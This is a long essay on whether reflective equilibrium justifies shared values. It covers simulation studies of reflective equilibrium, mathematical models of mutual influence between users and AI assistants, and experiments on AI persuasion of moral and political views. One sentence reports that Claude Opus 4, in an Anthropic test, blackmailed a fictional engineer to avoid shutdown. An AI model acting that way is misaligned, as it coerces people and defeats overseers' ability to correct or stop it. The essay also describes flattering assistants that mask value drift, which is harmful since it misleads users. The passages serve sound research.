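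Even when the weights are fixed, one person can have two equilibria. In another of their examples, a person starts with five commitments. One principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth. A rival principle implies the last three and contradicts the second. The two principles are incompatible, but they do equally well because the example is symmetrical. The program breaks such ties at random, and the person reaches full equilibrium with either principle. A small change in where she starts can leave her with only one equilibrium. If she had started with the negation of the fourth commitment, she would have ended up with the first principle.

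### Twenty-six thousand starting points

Andreas Freivogel, a philosopher at the University of Bern, used the model to find out how common such results are. He had a computer generate 13,000 topics, each with seven sentences, their negations and five to eight arguments. The sentences had no content, so all that mattered was how the arguments connected them. Each topic had two random sets of initial commitments, as if two people had brought different views to it, which made 26,000 setups in all. Every setup used the same weights as the first trolley calculation.

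In 13,621 of the setups, or 52 per cent, the person could reach at least one full equilibrium. In 10,440 of those, or 77 per cent, she could reach only one. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648, or 27 per cent, had the same one. Kelly and McGrath granted that a person would reach only one equilibrium, which is usually true in the model when she can reach any, and they were right that this doesn't make people agree.

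Full agreement may be too much to expect. Freivogel also checked whether two people's commitments were *compatible*, meaning that someone could hold both sets without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of pairs were compatible at the start, compared with 31 per cent of pairs in full equilibrium. Reflection made 27 per cent of the incompatible pairs compatible, but it also made 17 per cent of the compatible pairs incompatible. Compatible pairs can become incompatible when only a very untidy theory would cover both people's initial commitments. Each person then prefers a neater theory, and the two theories contradict each other.

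The rise in compatible pairs from 7 to 31 per cent overstates how far people moved towards one another. Two people also count as incompatible if either of them holds contradictory commitments. Random commitments are often contradictory and a full equilibrium never is, so some of the rise came from individuals removing their own contradictions. Even then, more than two thirds of the pairs remained incompatible.

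Freivogel then tested the most extreme version of the objection, that reflection can justify anything. For each of 30 further topics, the computer tried every possible starting point. A person can accept a sentence, reject it or leave it open, so seven sentences allow 3<sup>7</sup>, or 2,187, sets of commitments, one of which is empty. In a typical topic, 870 of the other 2,186 sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones (both figures are medians). If reflection brings hundreds of starting points to 22 results, it does more than reshuffle people's prejudices.

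In all 30 topics, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. This variety came from where people started, since only 8 of 30,879 simulations gave one person a set of equilibria that covered both sides of every question.

The demand for a systematic theory seems to explain most of the agreement. There are fewer simple theories with wide scope than there are sets of opinions, so people who insist on having such a theory have fewer ways to differ. More pairs became compatible when Freivogel raised the weight on systematicity, and fewer when Freivogel lowered it. The demand would presumably do less to produce agreement among people who think morality is too complicated for a few principles.

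### Ten people who start alike

Freivogel's people had all their sentences from the start, but philosophers usually meet cases one at a time, often because someone has just invented a new one. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled this kind of reflection with groups of ten agents who never talk to each other.

The model represents each case by its answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of answers that may differ from the central case. An agent may also have an intuition that she should accept or reject a case. If she has no intuition, or her intuition agrees with her principle, she sorts the case according to the principle. If they conflict, she can change the central case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the decision. She never re-sorts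 a case, and no case comes up more than twice, so every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium of her own.

Two such agents can come to disagree. Suppose that Ana and Ben are working out when people have a duty to help. They ask whether the person in need is nearby, whether the need is serious, whether help would work, and whether the helper caused the harm. Their central case is a nearby person in serious need, whom they could help and did not harm. Their tolerance is one answer in four, so their principle implies a duty only in cases that differ from the central case in at most one answer. They then consider a distant person whom the helper did harm. This case differs in two answers, so their principle implies that there is no duty, but both feel sure that there is one.

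A small change to the central case would fix this. Ana makes her central case a nearby person whom the helper harmed, while Ben makes his a distant person whom the helper did not harm. Both principles now cover the troublesome case, but only Ben's implies a duty to help a distant stranger whom the helper never harmed. Their principles differ even though Ana and Ben started with the same principle, met the same case, had the same intuition about it and made no mistakes.

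There are many places for such agents to end up. With five questions there are 32 possible central cases and four useful levels of tolerance for each, which makes 128 principles. Two agents who picked at random would agree less than 1 per cent of the time. When the agents started with different principles, Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that a group of ten usually finished with close to ten equilibria. Starting with the same principle helped, but the agents often drifted apart anyway. To keep the number of equilibria low, they also had to share:

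- a usual way of handling conflicts between principle and intuition
- a ranking of which features of a case matter most
- the proportion of cases about which they had intuitions
- the order in which they considered the cases

Even this did not guarantee agreement, and it would be astonishing if a group of real people met all these conditions.

More surprisingly, the agents diverged more when they had more intuitions, although extra intuitions might be expected to bring people together as extra evidence would. Agents who start with the same principle already agree, and if they have no intuitions they keep applying it. Each conflict between the principle and an intuition gives them another chance to make different choices, as Ana and Ben did, and the differences build up.

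Most of the simulations used random intuitions, so it is not very surprising that these scattered the agents. Baumgaertner and Lassiter therefore also tried patterned intuitions, where agents felt inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain feature and to reject it only if it lacked that feature. This helped when agents had intuitions about roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer, but made no difference when they had more. The model's design may be partly responsible. No combination of a central case and a tolerance amounts to the rule "accept every case with this feature", so the agents could not adopt the principle their intuitions supported.

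### Few results or too many

Models this small can show that careful reflection may lead people to different places, even when they start alike, and that it doesn't always leave everyone where they began. They can't show how often real people would agree. Real people don't start from random commitments. Almost everyone thinks that cruelty for fun is wrong, for example, and shared judgments like this should make agreement more likely. On the other hand, real topics are much larger. When the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer applied the method to a precautionary principle, the topic had over a hundred elements. A hundred sentences would allow 3<sup>100</sup> sets of commitments, a number with 48 digits. Freivogel expects a topic of that size to produce many more ties.

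Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their findings carry over to real life because the agents in their model had an easier task than people do. If even these agents rarely agree, people with messier methods should do no better. This is a reasonable inference about people who reflect alone, but most people talk to each other, which can make agreement easier. In an overview of recent work on the method, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a later model in which Baumgaertner and Lassiter let agents tell one another how they had classified each case. The more the agents communicated, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle.

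Freivogel takes the simulations to support pluralism, the view that reflection can justify several positions on a topic but not just any position. Michael DePaul, who defends the method, had predicted a similar result, a small number of significantly different moral views. Beisbart and Brun point out that physicists also have rival theories of what happens when someone measures a quantum system, each better than the others in some respects, and that nobody blames this on a faulty theory of justification. Sayre-McCord, a coherentist, accepts in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* that one person may be justified in holding a belief that another would be justified in rejecting.

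Critics can accept all of Freivogel's numbers and still say that the method has failed. Someone who wants to know whether she may use the switch learns that some careful people will end up permitting it and others forbidding it. Knowing that there are only 22 complete systems to choose from does not help her much, because those systems disagree about the one sentence she asked about.

Stable results can be few relative to the possible starting points and still be numerous in total. If ten topics had no bearing on one another and each had 22 equilibria, a person could combine those equilibria in 22<sup>10</sup> ways, or about 27 trillion. That would still be a tiny fraction of the possible starting points. Connections between topics would reduce the number, which is why supporters of wide reflective equilibrium want people to take as much as they can into account.

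How reflection shortens the list also matters. Checking alibis helps the police because guilty people rarely have good ones. Dropping every suspect with a complicated story would also shorten the police's list, but it would help only if the culprit were likely to have a simple one. In Freivogel's simulations, hundreds of starting points are reduced to 22 results largely by the preference for simple theories. Whether this is progress depends on whether the moral truth, if there is one, is simple, and nothing in the model settles that.

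A coherentist might be able to eliminate a few of the 22, because they need not be equally coherent. The theory matches the commitments perfectly in all of them, but some of the theories may be more systematic than others. In the model, though, every theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, so that score can't separate two such theories. Faithfulness can't separate them either, because it is measured by comparing each person's commitments only with her own starting point.

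So the critics seem to be right about the premise the alternative systems objection needs, though not about the stronger charge that any values are acceptable. Stable, well-organised systems of values can contradict each other even when nobody has made a mistake. Which one a person reaches depends heavily on the judgments she starts with, and sometimes on the order in which she considers them.

Folke Tersman, a Swedish philosopher who defends reflective equilibrium, thinks people could reduce the disagreement by taking each other more seriously. He argues that someone who finds that equally thoughtful and well-informed people reject one of her judgments should stop treating it as a considered judgment and reflect without it. This would remove many differences in starting points. But Tersman admits that it would also leave people with fewer judgments to test their principles against, and so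 with more ties between principles.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's later model suggests that conversation is a more effective way to bring people to agreement. In that model, each classification an agent announces becomes a precedent that the rest of the group uses, especially when their own principles and intuitions conflict. If Ana announces her decision about the distant stranger before Ben has made his, he may end up agreeing with her, but she may end up agreeing with him if he speaks first.

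## How people and AI can settle on almost any shared values

An assistant with millions of users talks to many of them before they have made up their minds, but a defender of Alder might see nothing wrong with this. People and assistants there adjusted to each other until neither had any reason to change, which looks like Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium carried out by two parties instead of one. The defender will say that if this method justifies a person's values, it also justifies the values that people and AI have reached together.

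### Reflective equilibrium as a method for training AI

Brophy (2025) makes the fullest case for using the method in alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values, in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*. Brophy thinks developers already do something similar without saying so. The raw text they train a model on resembles a person's unfiltered moral opinions, and the ratings people give its answers resemble considered judgments. Some developers also write principles for the model in a document they call a constitution. Testers then look for prompts that make the model misbehave, much as philosophers look for counterexamples, and the developers retrain it.

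Brophy's main complaint is that developers use the principles to correct the model's answers but seldom use the answers to revise the principles. In reflective equilibrium, everything is open to revision, so Brophy proposes that a lasting conflict between answers and principles should trigger a review of the principles, in which people also draw on ethical theory, law and research on bias. Part of the justification for the model's behaviour would then come from the process that produced it, not just from people liking its answers. A model whose answers people like can still behave badly. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave acceptable answers to ordinary prompts, but in one of Anthropic's tests it blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

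These claims are fairly modest. Brophy says that a language model has no moral beliefs to bring into equilibrium, so its designers do the reflecting. Brophy also does not claim that a whole population and its AI systems are justified in whatever they settle on. The defender of Alder has to add that claim, but it is a small step. If designers keep revising their principles in light of public judgment, and public judgment keeps changing in response to the models, the whole process starts to look like one large exercise in reflective equilibrium. Brophy also suggests tracking the distance between the ratings a developer's system predicts and the ratings people give, and treating a large distance as a sign of disequilibrium. This is a sensible check on a model, but the distance also shrinks when people adopt the model's view.

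Brophy accepts that the method may have several equilibria and proposes to compare them as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the evidence. If that leaves a tie, developers could rely on public deliberation or write different constitutions for different communities. But Alder and Birch would probably both survive the comparison, and public deliberation in Alder would favour Alder's view. Brophy also takes a more promising requirement from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Background theories, such as a psychological theory of how loneliness affects people, should have support that is largely independent of the moral judgments they help to assess. This could break a tie if the loop has left any such independent support.

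### The objection in four steps

Applied to people and AI, the alternative systems objection runs as follows:

1. If an equilibrium between human and AI values is justified, its coherence is what justifies it.
2. Mutual adjustment between people and AI has many possible equilibria, and these are incompatible with one another.
3. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start and how strongly each influences the other, and neither of these bears on whether the resulting values are any good.
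4. So the fact that they have reached an equilibrium is no evidence of moral progress.

The first step comes from the defender, and the critic grants it for the sake of argument. The third step is new. The original objection required only that coherent rivals exist, but this one also depends on a claim about how a society comes to hold one of them. If mutual adjustment usually led people to the best system available, the number of worse ones would hardly matter.

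If people and AI would settle on shared values whether or not their values were improving, then learning that they have settled doesn't make it any more or less likely that their values have improved. Testimony from witnesses who do no better than chance is worthless as evidence for the same reason.

One might reply that starting points do bear on merit. If people started with good judgments, a loop that kept them close to those judgments would have helped them. A critic can accept this, because the evidence would then come from the initial credibility of the judgments, as C. I. Lewis thought, and not from the coherence of the final system. The loop would also have to preserve the good judgments, and how well it does so depends on the strengths of influence.

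### A user, an assistant and their conditions

The mathematical model that Tomašev and colleagues built makes it possible to check the second and third steps. It represents a person's values as a position in a space with many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to see how it works. Let 0 stand for the belief that visiting one's grandmother is a strict duty, and 1 for the belief that it is only a pastime. Three positions on this scale matter:

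- *V* is the user's own values.
- *M* is the AI's model of her values, which is where the assistant places her on the scale.
- *E* is the values that fit the prevailing conditions, meaning those that bring people the most utility as things stand.

Three rates control how *V* and *M* move at each step. The first is AI influence, or α (alpha), the share of the gap between *V* and *M* that the user closes by moving towards the assistant. The second is the AI learning rate, or λ (lambda), the share of the same gap that the assistant closes by moving towards her. The third is *w*, the share of the gap between *V* and *E* that the user closes by learning from conditions. So:

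change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that an assistant that closely follows its model of the user will also influence her more.

The next three cases use these equations but are not from the paper. At the start of each, the user believes that visits are a duty, which is also the view that fits her conditions, and the assistant is completely wrong about her. So *V* = 0, *M* = 1 and *E* = 0.

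**No learning from conditions.** If *w* = 0, neither *V* nor *M* moves once they are equal, whatever number they have reached. Every point on the scale is therefore an equilibrium. The quantity λ*V* + α*M* shows where the pair will stop, because it never changes. At each step the user's move adds λα(*M* − *V*) to it, and the assistant's move subtracts the same amount. Since *V* and *M* are equal at the end, both must finish at

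(λ*V* + α*M*) / (λ + α),

where *V* and *M* are the starting values. If both rates are 0.1, as in the paper's default settings, the user and the assistant meet halfway, at 0.5. If α is 0.4, the user moves four times as far as the assistant does, and they meet at 0.8. A better first guess would also have changed the result. If the assistant had placed her at 0.2 to begin with, they would have met at 0.1 with equal rates. With suitable starting values and rates, the pair can stop anywhere on the scale, and wherever they stop, the assistant describes the user perfectly and she agrees with it completely.

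**Learning from fixed conditions.** Now let *w* be 0.05, again the paper's default, and let *E* stay at 0. The assistant first pulls the user away from her original view, and she reaches about 0.35 after ten steps. But *E* keeps drawing her back, and the assistant follows her. They always end at 0, wherever they started and however strong the assistant's influence is. A stronger influence only slows the return. In the long run, the remaining distance halves about every 31 steps if α is 0.1, and about every 75 steps if α is 0.4.

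**Learning from conditions that follow the user.** People partly make the conditions they live under, and Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to allow for this. If most people in Alder think visits are optional, employers may stop giving staff time off for them, and the bus company may drop its Sunday service to the care home. Believing in the duty then becomes a greater burden. Suppose that *E* closes 0.05 of its gap to *V* at each step, while *w* is 0.05 and the other two rates are 0.1. The user and the assistant move toward each other at the same rate, and so do the user and her conditions, so the sum *V* + *M* + *E* stays at its starting value of 1, and all three settle at one third.

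| What the user learns from | Final values if α = 0.1 | Final values if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the assistant | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Conditions that stay fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions that follow her | 0.33 | 0.67 |

So an anchor selects one equilibrium only if the loop does not move it. The difference is partly one of degree, since the user stays closer to where she started when her conditions change slowly. If *E* followed her at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05, all three would settle at about 0.14. In the third case, though, the user would never notice that anything had moved, because at one third she fits her conditions perfectly and gets as much utility as the model allows, just as she did at 0.

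Friends would not help her much. Tomašev and colleagues prove that if everyone faces the same conditions and any two people influence each other equally, social influence brings people's values closer together without changing the path of the population's average values.

The model contains no principles, arguments or cases, so an equilibrium in it is only an agreement, which is much weaker than coherence. Real people would resist some equilibria because they could not make sense of them. If only coherent systems can last, the continuous line of equilibria might shrink to something like Freivogel's 22 results. Starting positions and strengths of influence would still matter, since something must determine which of the 22 a society reaches. To answer the objection, a defender of the shared values would have to show that people can recognise the better arguments, whichever way the assistant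 influences them, and that this ability does not depend on the assistant. The model doesn't rule that out, because it doesn't include arguments.

### Anchors that hold, and whether they are any good

*E* reflects what fits a society's conditions, not what is morally right. In an economy that runs on slave labour, the free people who do best may be those who see nothing wrong with slavery. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims about *E*, and that resisting what a society rewards may sometimes be morally necessary. They list as a limitation that their model cannot distinguish healthy adaptation from harmful drift, such as a gradual loss of human rights protections. In a society losing such protections, an assistant that held people to their older values might do some good.

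Alder has a shortage of carers and a good supply of cheap, patient companions. The values that fit these conditions may well be close to 1. If so, learning from conditions would reliably lead everyone to Alder's view, wherever they started, for reasons unrelated to what people owe their grandmothers. A single equilibrium defeats the second step of the objection, but it does not show that the equilibrium is good.

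A company could supply a different anchor by training its assistant towards a fixed set of values. The paper represents these values as a position *C* and sets a separate rate for the assistant's pull towards it. If the user learns nothing from conditions, she and the assistant end at *C* wherever they started. If she does learn from them, she ends between *E* and *C*, exactly halfway with the default rates and a pull of 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues worry that such training would draw different communities towards the same values. The values people settle on would also depend heavily on who wrote the document setting out the company's values.

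Brophy wants developers to keep revising such documents, which is reasonable if the first draft is likely to contain mistakes. But if a company revises *C* to match what its users have come to think, *C* will move with the loop, just as *E* did in the third case, and may no longer anchor their values. Daniels's requirement of independent support is an attempt to allow corrections without losing the anchor, by permitting revisions only for reasons that did not come out of the loop.

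Even a fixed anchor works only if people can see it. Suppose the user's assistant reads the news for her, summarises the research on loneliness and tells her how her grandmother is doing. Tomašev and colleagues model this by replacing the conditions she learns from with a mixture of the real *E* and the assistant's own *M*. As the share of *M* grows, her learning from conditions falls towards zero and the assistant's influence rises. If everything she learns comes through the assistant, she is back in the first case, except that the assistant influences her more strongly. With the default rates, the pair would stop at 0.6, even though *E* stayed at 0.

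### The trust trap

Conditions usually change before anyone has fully adapted to them. In the paper's model, if *E* drifts steadily, the user lags behind it by the speed of the drift multiplied by (α + λ)/(λ*w*). If *E* moves by 0.002 per step and the other rates keep their default values, the user lags by 0.04 when the AI has no influence on her, 0.08 when α is 0.1 and 0.20 when α is 0.4. In both cases with AI influence, the gap between her and the assistant is only 0.02.

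In the model, people decide how much to rely on an assistant by how closely it matches their own values, not by how well it fits conditions. At the default setting, a user whose values differ from the assistant's by 0.02 relies on it more than 99 per cent of the time. With α at 0.4, she is five times as far behind as she would be without AI, but the assistant seems to understand her almost perfectly, so she has no reason to use it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. In one simulation, they changed the conditions suddenly and by a large amount. People whose assistants had a weak influence adapted quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong influence stayed far out of step and kept using them. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even that small gap.

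The paper's remedy is *adaptive alignment*. The assistant would reduce its influence when the user is far from *E*, giving her time to adjust, and return to normal once she had caught up. It should also learn faster during this period, since otherwise it would later pull her back toward its outdated picture of her. This works well in the simulations, but a real developer would have to estimate the user's distance from *E* indirectly, as Tomašev and colleagues concede, and be confident that *E* was worth approaching. The remedy also fails where conditions have followed the user, as in the third case, because the distance is zero by the time everything has settled, so the assistant would detect no problem and return to full influence.

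### Counting the same evidence twice

These users move towards whatever influences them, so none of them makes a mistake in reasoning. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, people and an AI weigh evidence using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, but go wrong because they misjudge where some of that evidence came from.

One AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity, such as the average length of a hospital stay. At every step, each person makes a new noisy but unbiased measurement and combines all her measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI has no measurements of its own and combines everyone's estimates. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes hers. So she counts her own evidence twice, and the AI incorporates her inflated confidence into the estimate that everyone receives at the next step.

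People and the AI may discount what they hear. The AI multiplies the weight of each person's reported estimate by λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person multiplies the weight of the AI's by λ<sub>2</sub>. (Both are unrelated to the learning rate λ.) Under the theorem, everyone's estimate approaches the true value with probability 1 if (*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> is at most 1. If it is greater than 1, that probability is 0, and the group becomes ever more confident of a wrong answer.

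With 100 people and one AI, the threshold is 100 × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> = 1. If both sides discount each other's reports to a tenth of their stated weight, they are exactly at the threshold. If they discount to 0.09, each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.81. The echoes fade after making each measurement count about five times in total, so new measurements eventually correct the old ones. If they discount to 0.11, each round trip multiplies the weight by 1.21, and after 50 round trips the first measurements count almost 14,000 times. New measurements are still accurate and still arrive at a steady rate, but they no longer make a noticeable difference.

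The error comes from noise in the earliest measurements, and this noise differs between groups. This is path dependence, since two groups with the same trust, methods and true value will lock in different answers. The result also holds if trust differs between people and changes over time, provided it changes slowly and stays far enough above the threshold.

The theorem does not give the size of the error. In a big group, independent early errors mostly cancel out, so the answer everyone locks in may be quite close to the truth. The threshold is also harder to pass in practice than in theory, because people usually give each person's view less weight as a group grows. A poll of five million strangers may affect a reader less than a talk with five friends. The paper also mentions opposing forces, including fact-checking and abilities an AI has acquired without learning from people.

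Most importantly, the theorem concerns beliefs about a fact. The quantity has a true value, and everybody can measure it. It is disputed whether moral judgments resemble measurements of anything, so the theorem cannot show that Alder's values are false. But its account of confidence applies even if there is no moral truth. If the people of Alder treat their assistants' opinions as independent of their own, they will become more and more certain about dignity without learning anything new about it. In the table of witnesses, the second witness who always copied the first added nothing. The people of Alder would be counting such a copy as a new witness, and then counting a copy of that copy as another.

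### When there is only one place to settle

Mutual influence can lead to a single equilibrium, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical condition that guarantees this. The paper is about predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. When the bank trains a new model on the results, its data come from customers who have already reacted to the old one.

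A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so a developer who retrains it on those data will get the same model back. This is a precise version of a self-confirming state. People might mistake it for success because the model's predictions "look optimal in hindsight", as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) puts it.

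Perdomo and Zrnic's group proved that there is exactly one stable model, and that repeated retraining will find it from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount, while γ and β describe the developer's measure of error. A large γ means the error rises steeply as the model moves away from the best fit, and a small β means the slope of the error changes only gradually when the model or the data change. Roughly, the condition is that people don't react too strongly to the model. When it holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this is one half, two companies' models will be at least a thousand times closer after ten rounds.

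If Alder and Birch had met this condition, the difference between 48 and 52 in 100 would have faded with each new assistant, and the two societies would have ended up with the same view regardless of their early raters. The second step of the objection therefore does not hold for every possible loop between people and AI.

But a unique equilibrium can still be far from where people would have gone without AI. Suppose that people would stand at 0.1 on the visiting scale without AI, and that the AI adds eight tenths of its own position to theirs, so that *V* = 0.1 + 0.8*M*. Each year a company retrains its assistant to match what people now think. An assistant that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.18, then about 0.24. One that starts at 1 moves to 0.9, then 0.82, then about 0.76. Both approach 0.5, the only point where people and the assistant agree, which is five times as far along the scale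 as people would be without AI. If the AI added only four tenths of its position, they would agree at about 0.17, so the result still depends on how strongly the AI influences people, even though it doesn't depend on where the assistant starts.

In this example, unlike the first case of Tomašev and colleagues' model, users always keep something of their own, the 0.1 that no assistant can remove. If they kept nothing and took on the assistant's position, every point would again be self-confirming. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people have such a core of values and how large it is.

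Even when there is only one equilibrium, it can be bad by the developer's own standard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the only stable model has the largest error of all the available models when each is judged on the data it would produce. Retraining leads directly to that model, because the developer compares models only on the data that the current one has produced.

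Perdomo (2025) proves something similar about forecasts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecast can pass every test of whether its probabilities match what happens and still explain none of the differences between people. Suppose an app gives students their chances of passing an exam, and they believe it so completely that whatever chance it gives becomes true. If it gives everyone 50 per cent, half of them pass and its probabilities are exactly right, but they don't show which students will pass. If it had given everyone 100 per cent, everyone would have passed, and it would have been right about each student. Checking the app's record wouldn't reveal this, because the record covers only students who were told 50 per cent.

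When the condition is not met, there may be several stable models or none. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. In one example from the original paper, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model leads people to expect, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The condition probably does not cover today's assistants, because it requires a measure of error with a single lowest point, and the measures that developers use for large neural networks do not have one. Nobody has measured ε for moral opinions either. The theorem therefore leaves open whether people and AI have only one equilibrium or many.

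### Growth, balance and decline

A loop between people and AI might also have a good outcome. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model three interacting quantities: people's ability to think for themselves, the quality of the text and data they produce, and the capability of the models trained on it. The result depends mainly on how much of their thinking people hand over to AI. If they hand over little, all three quantities grow together. If they hand over a moderate amount, the quantities reach a balance that is fragile because it needs steady outside support, such as education and careful data selection. Above a critical level, human ability and data quality decline, and the models settle into a stable state with little diversity.

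Wu and colleagues did not fit their equations to data and present them only as a way to explore possibilities. The equations also describe knowledge rather than values. But their worst outcome is a stable equilibrium, just like the balanced one, so stability does not distinguish a healthy loop from a failing one. Agreement between models and people may not either, because in the declining regime Wu and colleagues expect models to match human writing more and more closely while representing the world less and less accurately.

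## Evidence that people and AI move each other's judgments

Tomašev and colleagues chose their rates of influence to explore what could happen, rather than measuring them in people. Their loop matters only if real assistants change what people value and real people change what assistants tell them. Many experiments have tested whether assistants influence people. People's influence on assistants is part of how developers build them, though developers don't always get the values they wanted. Only a few studies have followed influence around the whole loop.

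### From AI to people

The early experiments were mostly about opinions and facts. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These people were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph that favoured that side, and more likely to say they held that view. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the effect lasted at least two months. That chatbot argued against false beliefs, so influence alone does not show that something has gone wrong.

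*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended Jakesch's work to 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that this happened even to people who accepted none of the suggestions, so the shift cannot be explained only by people coming to believe what they had let the AI write.

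*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale when simply told to be persuasive, and by nearly 11 when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

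Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested moral judgments directly in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, using two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by total well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

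In half of the dilemmas a harmful act would produce the best outcome, and in the other half it would not. This design separates two tendencies that a single dilemma mixes up:

utilitarian score = share of harmful acts rejected when harm does not pay − share rejected when it does

deontological score = share rejected when harm pays ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten acts whose benefits don't outweigh their harms, and five of the ten whose benefits do, has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

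Each version of the model raised people's scores on the moral theory it argued for and left their scores on the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Some people may have remembered their earlier answers, since the dilemmas were the same each time.

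A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group and then asked everyone about 11 policies that the models had not discussed. The deontological version strengthened people's deontological leanings, and people with stronger deontological leanings gave less support to policies as different as abortion rights, gun restrictions and mandatory vaccination. The utilitarian version had no consistent effect on policy views. Lyu and colleagues assigned the models at random but not the leanings, so the evidence that leanings affect policy views is weaker than the evidence that the models affect leanings. If leanings do affect policy views, coherence among a person's values helps the influence spread, because an assistant that changes her mind about one case also puts pressure on views it never mentioned.

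*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five shifted people's judgments whether or not an argument came with it. This weakens a possible defence of Alder, that people were responding to good arguments. Following unexplained advice can be sensible if the adviser is reliable, but nobody has established that ChatGPT is reliable on trolley problems.

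Some of the other evidence on moral judgment is weaker than it looks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness about acts they had rated below 5. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and neither had moved back two weeks later. However, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The control ratings averaged about 5.4, near the middle of the scale, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that excluded this explanation, but the sample is small. It is also unclear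 whether AI changes moral judgments more than a person would. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found substantial changes in moral judgment, but had no comparison group that heard counterarguments from a human.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found in experiments that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions that most changed the attitudes people reported were not reliably the ones that most changed their behaviour.

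Most of these researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a machine that was trying to persuade them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use, building their own assistant and having 3,160 American voters use it for twelve weeks. During the last eight, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used a neutral assistant and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical referendum, the quiet persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

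The quiet assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered its arguments. Even among those who did, views moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. People whose conversations gave it more chances to raise the subject moved no further than the rest, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up. This counts against a model like that of Tomašev and colleagues, in which the assistant closes the same share of the gap at every step.

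These results are reassuring about a company that wants to slip one political opinion into everybody's conversations, but less so about Alder, where people bring up their grandmothers and ask what they ought to do, so the assistant doesn't have to introduce the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues had asked users to discuss social media with an assistant that was either balanced or slightly favourable towards it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

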